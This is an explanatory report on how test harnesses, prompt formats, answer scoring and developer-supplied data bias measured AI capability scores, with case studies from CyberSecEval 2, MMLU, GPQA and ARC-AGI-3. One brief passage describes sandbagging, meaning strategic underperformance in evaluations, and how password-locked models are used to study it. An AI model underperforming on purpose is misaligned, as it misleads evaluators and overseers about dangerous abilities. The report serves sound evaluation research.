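# How the test method and developer-supplied data bias measurements of AI capability

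## What a capability score measures and how it can be biased

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as answer graduate-level science questions, repair software or find a security flaw. Most of these tests use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that anyone can compare models. The result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of tasks solved. Such scores have long influenced AI research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) dates the start of the deep-learning boom to 2012, when a neural network beat the other algorithms on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images.

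Developers now also use scores outside research, to justify releasing a model. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes how this argument works for the risk of cyberattacks. A developer claims that its model poses no unacceptable risk, breaks that claim into scenarios (such as a non-expert using the model to attack critical infrastructure), chooses test tasks that stand in for each scenario, and shows that the model does badly on them. Each step requires an assumption, and one of these is that the test gave the model a fair chance to succeed.

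Safety policies similarly set risk thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that the policies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had at the time relied on tests to detect weaker "precursor" abilities before the dangerous ones arrived. Buyers read scores too. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. Forecasters extrapolate from past scores, often expressed as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

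A buyer loses money on a score that is too high, while a regulator looking for dangerous abilities has more to fear from one that is too low.

### The choices between a model and its score

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The paper uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the full set of procedures in a test: which items to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses.

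Someone first chooses the version of the model and, for models that reason before they answer, how much effort to allow. The effort setting matters enough that *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) treats GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two different models. The evaluator then selects tasks, writes a prompt and decides what form the answer must take.

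A task with many steps also needs a harness, the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. Many papers call it a scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) describes it as a loop in which the harness assembles the text the model will see, the model replies with an action, and the harness carries out the action and records the result, repeating until the harness's stopping rule ends the loop. The evaluator also sets the number of attempts and the token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and produce in one attempt.

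Scoring is the last step of a test, and it can change the result as much as any earlier step. One of the test sets that Wang and colleagues built has agents resolve hospital paperwork in a web browser, and gives credit for a task only if every check on the final state passes. Under one harness, the open-weight model Gemma 4 passed 38% of the checks on intermediate steps and completed 4% of the tasks, and either figure could be reported as the result.

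Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model to show what it can do, such as writing prompts, providing tools and memory, allowing multiple attempts, setting the computing budget, and giving the model extra training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a test and its score with better elicitation.

### Splitting a score into its parts

A simple equation keeps these influences apart:

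score = overall mean + model effect + method effect + model-by-method interaction + sampling error

Wang and colleagues use this form for medical agents, with the harness as the method. The overall mean is the average score over all the models and methods compared. The model effect is how far one model's average lies above or below that mean. The method effect is how much one way of running the test shifts scores, averaged over all models. The interaction is any extra advantage or handicap a particular model has under a particular method. Sampling error is chance variation in which tasks were in the test and how the model answered them.

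Take two invented models under two harnesses, and ignore luck for the moment.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Model B | 65 | 62 | 63.5 |
| Average | 62.5 | 66 | 64.25 |

Model B scores 5 points higher than model A under Harness 1, but A scores 8 points higher than B under Harness 2. The overall mean is 64.25, and the model effects are small, at +0.75 for A and −0.75 for B. The method effects are −1.75 for Harness 1 and +1.75 for Harness 2. On their own, they couldn't change the order because each harness would shift both models equally. The order changes because of the interaction between model and harness, which adds 3.25 points for A under Harness 2 and B under Harness 1, and subtracts 3.25 in the other two cases. A's score of 60 under Harness 1 is therefore 64.25 + 0.75 − 1.75 − 3.25.

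A plain method effect doesn't change a ranking, but it can push a model's score over a fixed risk threshold or keep it below one. Whether the interaction counts as an error depends on the question. A hospital about to install model A inside Harness 2 needs the score of 70, which includes the interaction, but for someone who wants to know which model is better in general, the interaction is an error. Hardy and colleagues make this distinction with data from agent leaderboards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rankings of complete model-and-harness systems had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, while the reliability of the rankings of the underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84.

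The averages also depend on which methods are in the table, so adding a third harness changes every term. For a safety question, the average may be the wrong reference, because the model's best performance is what matters. Model A's score of 60 is 5 points below its average but 10 points below its best score, and the elicitation gap is the 10-point difference.

The size of these terms varies a lot between real tests. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks and attributed about a quarter of the variation in outcomes to the harness and its interaction with the model. No harness was best for every model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was level with Claude Haiku 4.5 under one harness, ahead under a second and behind under a third, but it used only 15 tasks, so each task was worth almost 7 percentage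 points. In contrast, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) finds that harnesses had a negligible average effect on benchmarks of safe behaviour and that the choice of benchmark mattered far more. The effect of a given harness still differed between those benchmarks.

### Sampling error and bias

A bigger test reduces only one of the five terms, the sampling error. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool of tasks from which the test is drawn. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n) when tasks are drawn at random and each is either solved or not, where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For a score of 60% on 400 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/400), or about 2.4 points. On 4,000 tasks, it is about 0.8 points.

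Model A scores 60 under Harness 1, 5 points below its average of 65. The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 400 tasks, it runs from 55.2 to 64.8, which nearly reaches the average. With 4,000 tasks, it runs from 58.5 to 61.5. The extra tasks make the misleading score look more trustworthy but don't reduce the 5-point error. An error that keeps its size and direction however often the evaluator repeats the same test is a bias.

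*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states that more items, prompt wordings and repeat runs shrink the random part of the error within one test design. Error from a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, shrinks only when evaluators average over several designs. Hardy and colleagues estimate that with as few harnesses as the leaderboards they studied, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. These limits are a reason to use triangulation, which means judging a capability from several methods or sources whose errors are unlikely to be the same.

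People also often understate sampling error. Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage gets them all wrong. For DROP, one such reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller finds a true standard error of 1.34 points, while the simple formula gives 0.44. He also recommends comparing two models task by task on the same items, which removes the variation they share. If their scores on individual tasks correlate at 0.5, the variance of the difference can drop by a third. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual formula is unreliable below a few hundred items. Much agent testing uses benchmarks this small. Seven of the nine benchmarks in the main dataset of Hardy and colleagues have fewer than 200 tasks.

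### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

If a model solves a hard task whose answer it could not have guessed or looked up, it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the failure may have another cause, such as a confusing prompt, a missing tool, an exhausted token budget or a refusal. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be.

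When elicitation is mediocre, a pass is much stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a failure is that it lacks it. Suppose a model that has the ability passes the test 60% of the time, and a model that lacks it passes 1% of the time by luck. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 60, while a failure divides them by only about 2.5 (99% over 40%).

The same arithmetic suggests that "cannot establish upper bounds" is a little too strong in practice. If better elicitation lifts the capable model's pass rate to 95%, a failure divides the odds that the model is capable by about 20, which is real evidence. Barnett and Thiergart could reply that nobody knows whether the pass rate is 95%, because an evaluator can't count the prompts and tools she didn't think to try. They do allow that the bar is lower for misuse by people, since evaluators then need only be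 better than the attackers at getting results out of the model, and don't need to find everything in it. That may be feasible if the attacker is an amateur, but may not be if the attacker is a state.

Sandbagging is strategic underperformance in an evaluation, either by the model itself or arranged by its developer. It is harder to deal with than other causes of failure because a better prompt may not help. Researchers study it with password-locked models, which they train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a set string, so they know the model's true ability.

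### CyberSecEval 2

One benchmark's history in 2024 shows how wide an elicitation gap can get. In April, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024) presented a set of security tests from Meta. In one category, models had to exploit buffer overflows, a type of programming error, in small artificial programs. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1. Bhatt and colleagues judged from all their exploitation tests that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence.

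In June, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, objected that the benchmark gave the model a whole program and required an immediate answer in a fixed format. The model had no room to reason and no way to try anything out. They began with an independent replication, in which a party repeats a measurement by running the test itself instead of relying on the developer's result. With the original prompt they got 0.02, close to the published 0.05. Then they put the models in a harness called Naptime, which provided tools for reading code, running scripts and observing the program, and automatically checked each solution.

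| Average score, buffer-overflow tests | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

With the harness's tools, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.02 to 0.71 on a single attempt and reached 1.00 with ten attempts. Extra attempts without the tools raised it only to 0.20, so most of the gain came from the harness. Barnett and Thiergart describe the starting point as the model exploiting 5% of the vulnerabilities, which is slightly inaccurate and understates the gap. The benchmark gives half credit for a partial solution, and in Glazunov and Brand's rerun every success with the original prompt was partial, so GPT-4 Turbo fully solved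 nothing under those conditions.

The table also contains a real ranking reversal. With twenty attempts at the original prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.02. Under Naptime, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.99. Glazunov and Brand attribute the first result to chance, because the GPT models varied their answers more and so happened to get half credit more often. The weaker models gained little from the tools, partly because the prompt didn't state the goal of the task. Adding one sentence that stated it raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

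The gap was smaller in a second category, which had more varied memory errors. When both conditions used the same crash detector, GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score was 0.32 without Naptime and 0.36 with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with the tools than without. Glazunov and Brand also warn that isolated puzzles, each with a guaranteed flaw, are very different from real security research. A score of 1.00 is a lower bound on skill at the puzzles and is little evidence of skill at real research.

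### When a score is too high

Many of the generated programs in that second category had an unintended solution that was much easier than the intended one. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 over twenty attempts under Naptime before Glazunov and Brand removed this flaw and 0.55 afterward, so the flaw accounted for more than a quarter of the original score.

A model can also score well from memory if test items leak into its training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US government programme from 2026 that withholds its test data from developers for this reason. Even without a leak, evaluators can overestimate a model's capability if they adjust prompts until the scores on a particular set of tasks look good and then report those scores. Evaluators can guard against both problems by using held-out tasks, which the developer has not seen and which were not used to choose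 the method.

Selective reporting can also bias a score. If ten versions of a model all have a true score of 60% and each is tested on its own random sample of 400 tasks, the best of the ten scores will be, on average, nearly 4 points too high. A developer who publishes only that score overstates the model's capability, because the extra points are due to chance.

In all these cases, a model without the ability can pass. In the invented example above, if a leak raised such a model's pass rate from 1% to 40%, a pass would multiply the odds that a model has the ability by at most 2.5, down from 60. A score can be read as a lower bound on ability only when someone has ruled these cases out.

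### What the developer supplies

An outside evaluator often can't rule out these biases alone, because much of what the test depends on comes from the model's developer. Developer-supplied data means anything an evaluation takes from the developer: scores, test items, the model version tested, or statements about the model's training and ability. It also includes the developer's terms of access, which determine what the evaluator can measure. Each of these five kinds of data can bias a result upward or downward.

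| Supplied by the developer | Result too high | Result too low |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | The developer publishes the best of many runs, or a run with far more computing than users get | For a dangerous ability, it publishes a run with weak elicitation |
| Test items | It has trained on them, or picked ones that suit its model | It picks tasks that are harder than the real threat requires |
| Model version | It submits a version tuned for the test | It submits a version whose safeguards refuse the tasks |
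| Assurances | It wrongly states that the training data contained no test items | It wrongly states that the model was not sandbagging |
| Terms of access | It can veto publication, and unflattering results stay private | It allows little time, a small token budget or no extra training |

The likely direction of the bias depends on what the developer stands to gain. A high score on a coding or mathematics benchmark helps sell the product, while a low score on a test of whether the model can help with weapons makes the model easier to release. The bias can arise without any improper intent, because a team that is happy with a score has less reason to look for errors in it.

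Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed what companies disclosed and found that the choice of model version was a recurring problem. A model with safeguards may refuse a dangerous request that it could fulfil, and a test that counts refusals as failures will understate what the model can do. Google reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only for the version with safeguards, although its cloud customers could easily remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model on data they chose. Meta described some of its test models as "without guardrails", but those models still refused requests. OpenAI did better with o1, publishing results from before and after it added safeguards. Outside evaluators, including the UK AI Safety Institute, mostly tested the versions with safeguards, through the same kind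 of interface that customers use.

Developer assurances, which are statements that an outside evaluator relies on but can't check, are the hardest of the five to weigh. Bowen and colleagues note that Meta publicly described its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, reporting that it had not detected a meaningful uplift for malicious actors. The sentence didn't specify which version Meta had tested, or how. How much an evaluator has to take on trust depends largely on her access. If she has the training data, she can search it for the test items, but if she has only a customer's interface to the model, she has to ask the company whether the data included them.

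## Prompt and answer formats on question-answering benchmarks

The test method can affect scores even on a multiple-choice benchmark, where the model needs no tools and a program checks its single reply to each question against a key. The evaluator still has to decide how to present the question and how to read the answer, and two careful evaluators can decide differently.

### One question under several correct implementations

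An invented example is the question "Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?" with the options (A) oxygen, (B) argon, (C) nitrogen and (D) carbon dioxide. The correct answer is C.

The evaluator first puts the question into a template, a fixed text with blanks for the question and its options. The template may label the options "A)", "(A)" or "(1)", and it may ask for reasoning before the answer. She can then add worked examples, other questions with their answers, to show the model what a reply should look like. She can also add a system message, a standing instruction that comes before everything else. The temperature sets how random the model's choice of words is. At 0, the model always picks the most probable word. Finally, a program extracts the answer from the reply and compares it with the answer key.

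Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four public toolkits and found that no two handle GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, in exactly the same way.

| Toolkit | Asks for reasoning | Form of answer requested | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Yes | None stated | None | 0 |
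| OpenAI's simple-evals | Yes | A last line with "Answer:" and the letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | No | The letter of the option | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | No | A last line with "Answer:" and the letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

All four are reasonable ways to run the test. Problems arise when a reply doesn't have the form that the extraction program expects. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) describes a strict rule, which requires the reply to be exactly the right letter, and a tolerant one, which takes the first letter from A to E in the reply. A third possible rule uses the "Answer:" line that two of the templates request. Here is how the three rules would mark four replies to the question about the atmosphere, assuming that the tolerant rule counts only letters that stand alone.

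| Reply | Exact letter | First letter A to E | "Answer:" line |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Answer: C | Wrong | Right | Right |
| A common guess is oxygen, but it is C. | Wrong | Wrong (reads A) | Wrong |
| Nitrogen | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

A human marker would accept all four. A model that always replies in the second form would get 0% under the first rule and its true score under the other two.

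Epoch AI tested how much prompts and temperatures affect scores, using OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss at high reasoning effort. Average scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. With 198 questions, a score of 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, and Epoch AI saw variation of the same size when it repeated one implementation unchanged. The test therefore rules out a very large effect for this model but couldn't have detected one of 2 or 3 points. Epoch AI also reports that developers' published GPQA Diamond scores match independent runs, so the different templates have apparently not caused large differences in scores on that benchmark.

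### Studies that found large effects

Older models' scores varied much more with format. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone could change the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small open-weight model of that year, by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is the largest change across a collection of tasks and is a poor guide to current models, but later work has also found large effects.

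In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates one worked example from the next. They tried 30 separators, including the line break, comma and hash sign, on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from 57 subjects.

| Model | Best MMLU score (separator) | Worst MMLU score (separator) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (&) |
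| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 (!) | 41.5 (#) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing bracket) |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (@) | 33.0 (?) |

The gap was 16 to 29 points for the open-weight models and almost 46 for GPT-4o, but these are the extremes of 30 tries, and the typical deviation was much smaller. GPT-4o averaged 69.3 with a standard deviation of 8.8, so its score with the question mark was an outlier. Few evaluators would separate examples with a question mark. The gap also depends on the benchmark. For the same four open-weight models, it was between 2 and 10 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Adding one line that named the separator also helped, raising Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU by 14 points.

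In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes, all meant to preserve the question's meaning. They added typos and stray spaces, padded prompts with quotation marks or line breaks, inserted personas or emotional phrases, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

That percentage makes the disruption look larger than it is, because it counts every change of order, including swaps between neighbours with nearly equal scores. Romanou and colleagues also ran each test only once, so some swaps are probably due to chance. Rank correlations, which are 1 when two orderings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, are more informative. With no worked examples in the prompt, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.63 to 0.67 after padding with quotation marks or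 line breaks, and 0.87 to 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation or splitting words.

The conclusion one can draw depends on the kind of change, because evaluators choose their line breaks but don't normally put typos in their questions. The table gives the drop from the original score to the score on the worst version in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrase |
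|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that commercial models are about as sensitive as open-weight ones. Their results support this for typos but not for padding, which is closer to the choices that differ between toolkits. With padding, the two commercial models lost less than 2 points, while the small open-weight models lost up to 22.

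Their study also separates a question's difficulty from its sensitivity to the prompt. Let p be the share of prompt versions under which a model answers a given question correctly. Then, for each model:

total variance of the marks = variance of p across questions + average of p(1 − p)

Suppose one model answers half the questions correctly under every version and the other half under none, so all of its variance is in the first term. A second model answers each question correctly under half of the versions, so all of its variance is in the second term. Both score 50%, but only the first model's results reliably show which questions it can answer. The second term made up roughly half of the total variance in most of the open-weight models and over a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because with single runs the second term also includes any randomness in the replies.

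*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks from HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, using HELM's standard prompt and four alternatives that an evaluator might choose on purpose. When each model got its best prompt, average accuracy rose by 6 points and the model ranking changed on 5 of the 7 benchmarks.

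Some of the changes in ranking were trivial. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, OpenAI's o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet 77.1 to 76.3 under the standard prompt and trailed 78.4 to 80.6 under the best prompts, but each score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points. The change on MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations based on patient notes, is harder to dismiss. The best prompts raised Claude's score from 21.0 to 35.3 and o3-mini's only from 34.0 to 34.7, which closed a 13-point gap.

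Format explains little of the average gain. Moving HELM's instruction into a more structured layout raised the mean score from 60.5 to 61.4. Asking the model to reason step by step raised it to 66.2, and using software to search for better examples and instructions raised it only to 66.3. The study is mostly evidence that a test underestimates ordinary models if it doesn't let them reason. The 6-point figure slightly overestimates what a good prompt adds, because Aali and colleagues identified each model's best prompt from its scores on the test itself.

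### Answers that the scorer can't read

Some of these losses may have nothing to do with what the model knows. Mehta tested this by measuring both how often the answer was correct and how often the scorer could find an answer at all. He gave four open-weight models 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks, in five formats, with five runs of each, for 140,000 replies in total. The formats were the answer alone, JSON (a data format with named fields), labelled lines, labelled lines between markers, and reasoning followed by an answer.

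His Format Sensitivity Index is the model's accuracy under its best format minus its accuracy under its worst. A second index is the same difference in the share of readable replies. Both appear below in percentage points, averaged over the seven benchmarks.

| Model | Range in accuracy | Range in readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
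| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Under the JSON format, the instruction forbade markdown, the notation that chat programs use for layout, but 85% of Phi-4's replies began with a markdown marker for a block of code. The scorer could parse only 2.8% of the replies, and the measured accuracy was 0.7%. Phi-4's failure to follow the instruction matters to someone who needs machine-readable output, but the 0.7% score is useless as a measure of its knowledge.

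Across all combinations of model, benchmark and format, each point of lost readability went with a loss of about 0.82 points of accuracy. Part of this relationship is automatic, because the scorer marks every unreadable reply as wrong. If models got 80% of their readable answers right and the format had no other effect, the expected slope would be roughly 0.8. Mehta also limited every reply to 24 tokens (short pieces of text, often words), which is very little for the format that asks for reasoning first. The limit could have caused some of the losses under that format.

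Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. They ran seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the results in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method compared the probabilities the model assigned to each option, without reading any reply. The alternative used a model judge, a second language model that sees the question, the answer key and the full reply and decides whether the reply matches the key.

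Under the traditional method, relabelling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge. Gemma-2's accuracy on that benchmark ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The average correlation between the four models' rankings under different templates also rose, from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond.

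A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues found that rankings were equally stable (0.96) with the judge and with a program that recognises equivalent expressions.

Their argument is convincing for the largest swings, but it doesn't cover everything. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they changed both the scorer and whether the model wrote out a reply, so some of the added stability may come from letting it write. The correlation on GPQA Diamond is also still low, at 0.50. When people read Gemma-2's replies to 50 of those questions, they reached the same verdict under all 12 templates for only 52% of the questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. On the remaining questions, the answers themselves changed between right and wrong. These changes can cancel out in the average, so the total score may be stable even when the marks on half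 the questions are not.

Su and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of keys and values and asked it to look up one key. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. A line break raised the model's internal attention score for the right key by 25% compared with a space, which suggests that the separator changed how well the model processed the prompt.

Model judges also make errors. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), three judge models scored the same 200 samples. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.67 is the usual minimum, their agreement was 0.68 when they checked facts in answers to questions and 0.55 when they checked facts in summaries. Comparing a reply with a one-letter key is much easier, and Hua and colleagues found that two judges gave almost identical scores on ARC-Challenge.

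### A case where the prompt mattered little

Dalerci and colleagues also tested prompts directly by asking 15 models to summarise 850 EU legal documents with a generic prompt, their benchmark's normal prompt, and a detailed prompt that listed the sections a summary should have. The typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models.

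Even so, models moved by up to 7 places in the overall ranking and up to 10 on one of the three measures behind it. This happened because the models in the middle of the table had such close scores that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move one past several others. The top and bottom groups stayed apart under all three prompts.

This test used summarisation, so it can't show how much prompts affect scores on multiple-choice questions. Dalerci and colleagues chose summarisation because it gives a model the most freedom in how to respond, and they expected prompts to matter more there than elsewhere. But scoring a summary doesn't require a program to find an answer letter. The small effect is what one would expect if failed extraction causes many of the large score swings on question-answering benchmarks.

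### Reasoning models

Epoch AI thinks the prompt typically has a small effect when modern reasoning models take simple benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond. Its own test of gpt-oss and the HELM study are both consistent with this. In the HELM study, o3-mini, the only reasoning model, gained an average of 2.3 points from its best prompts, while the small Qwen3 4B gained 12.6.

o3-mini was an exception to the average. On the larger set of GPQA questions that HELM uses, its score rose from 57.6% to 66.6% when Aali and colleagues moved the same instruction into their structured layout, without asking it to reason. Because o3-mini reasons before it answers under either prompt, a lack of reasoning is unlikely to explain the 9-point gain. The form of the answer may explain it.

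*Brittlebench* includes newer commercial models but provides less evidence about reasoning than its list of models suggests. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 only with minimal reasoning, so its losses are a poor guide to its behavior at high effort. They did test Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning on questions with typos, missing words or extra spaces. Reasoning reduced the average loss slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The largest format effects come from other studies. Mehta tested only open-weight models, and Su and colleagues tested GPT-4o and open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters. A new test would be needed to establish whether those numbers apply to a current reasoning model.

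Long reasoning can also leave no answer to extract, because a reply may reach its length limit while the model is still reasoning. Epoch AI found that the larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA Diamond, and that some companies that host the model for customers have lower limits. Other hosts returned empty replies or cut them off early. In one case, the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, so its low, medium and high settings all performed the same. Epoch AI considers the choice of hosting company the largest source of variation in scores for open-weight models.

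### Choosing the prompt after seeing the scores

When scores depend on the prompt, an evaluator can favour a model by choosing the prompt after seeing the results. If each model may have its own prompt, a model can come first whenever its best score is higher than every rival's worst score. In the MMLU results from Su and colleagues, this is true of all three smaller open-weight models when compared among themselves. Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest best score of the three, 52.0, but this is still higher than the worst scores of Gemma-2-9B (30.8) and Qwen2.5-7B (41.5). Qwen2.5-7B's best score, 65.0, is also higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama's worst, 64.2. Su and colleagues show that an evaluator can also favour a model less conspicuously, by choosing a separator that benefits it and using that separator for all the models.

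Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) studied prompt sensitivity in embedding models in *One prompt is not enough*. These models convert text into a list of numbers so a search engine can find texts with similar meanings, and many accept a short instruction describing the task. They don't generate answers, so failed answer extraction can't explain their sensitivity to prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six small models (up to 0.6 billion parameters) on 11 datasets with about 40 plausible prompts per task, then simulated a leaderboard.

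Giving one model its best prompts and all the others their worst could put any of the six models first, including bge-small, which was last under the default prompts. A developer could do this in a launch announcement if it runs all the models itself, but not on the public leaderboard, where each developer controls only the prompts for its own model. In a milder simulation, giving bge-large its best prompts while the other models kept their defaults lifted it from fifth place to third.

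Published scores partly fit this pattern. For most of the models, the leaderboard score was usually above the median score from plausible prompts, but the default prompts understated the BGE models' performance on several tasks. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call the selective reporting of a favourable prompt "prompt hacking", and stress that it can happen without intent to deceive.

The highest-scoring prompt may not be better than the others. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 prompts on three small open-weight models, using five random samples of questions from MMLU and five from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 200 questions per sample, the prompt that won most often came first in only one to three of the five samples. Clearly bad prompts stayed at the bottom, so the overall ranking could look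 stable even when the winner changed. For Microsoft's Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, the rank correlation between samples was 0.91, yet three different prompts finished first.

When several prompts are tried and the best one is kept, its score includes some luck unless it is measured on questions that weren't used to choose it. The search software in the HELM study avoids this problem by picking its examples and instructions using only training questions. A developer could still favour its own model by searching hard for a prompt that suits it and leaving rivals with the default, so a fair comparison also has to give each model the same number of tries.

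## OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

In a test with hundreds of turns, the harness determines how much of the earlier turns a model can see when it picks its next action. In 2026, this setting changed the scores of OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, by tens of percentage points.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, released the benchmark in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. They take one action per turn, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell, and nothing moves until they act. The first level is easy, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

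ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, split into a public set of 25, a semi-private set of 55 and a fully private set of 55. ARC Prize uses the fully private set for its competition and the semi-private set to test commercial models. It has to send the semi-private games through the developers' systems, so it requires the developers to agree not to keep the data. ARC Prize acknowledges in its testing policy that some leakage is still possible over time.

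### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. For each level that the model completes:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

Ten members of the public try each game. The human baseline for a level is the upper median number of actions among those who completed it, for example the third-lowest of five. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, and level 3 three times as much. A model that completes the first three of five levels at the baseline scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on each of the three, it scores 10%.

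ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each game. But OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model that uses five times the human number of actions on a level. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4%. But a model stopped on one level can't play the later ones. Suppose a model needs six times the human number of actions on the first of five levels but would match people on the other four. It would score 93.5% without the limit and 0% with it.

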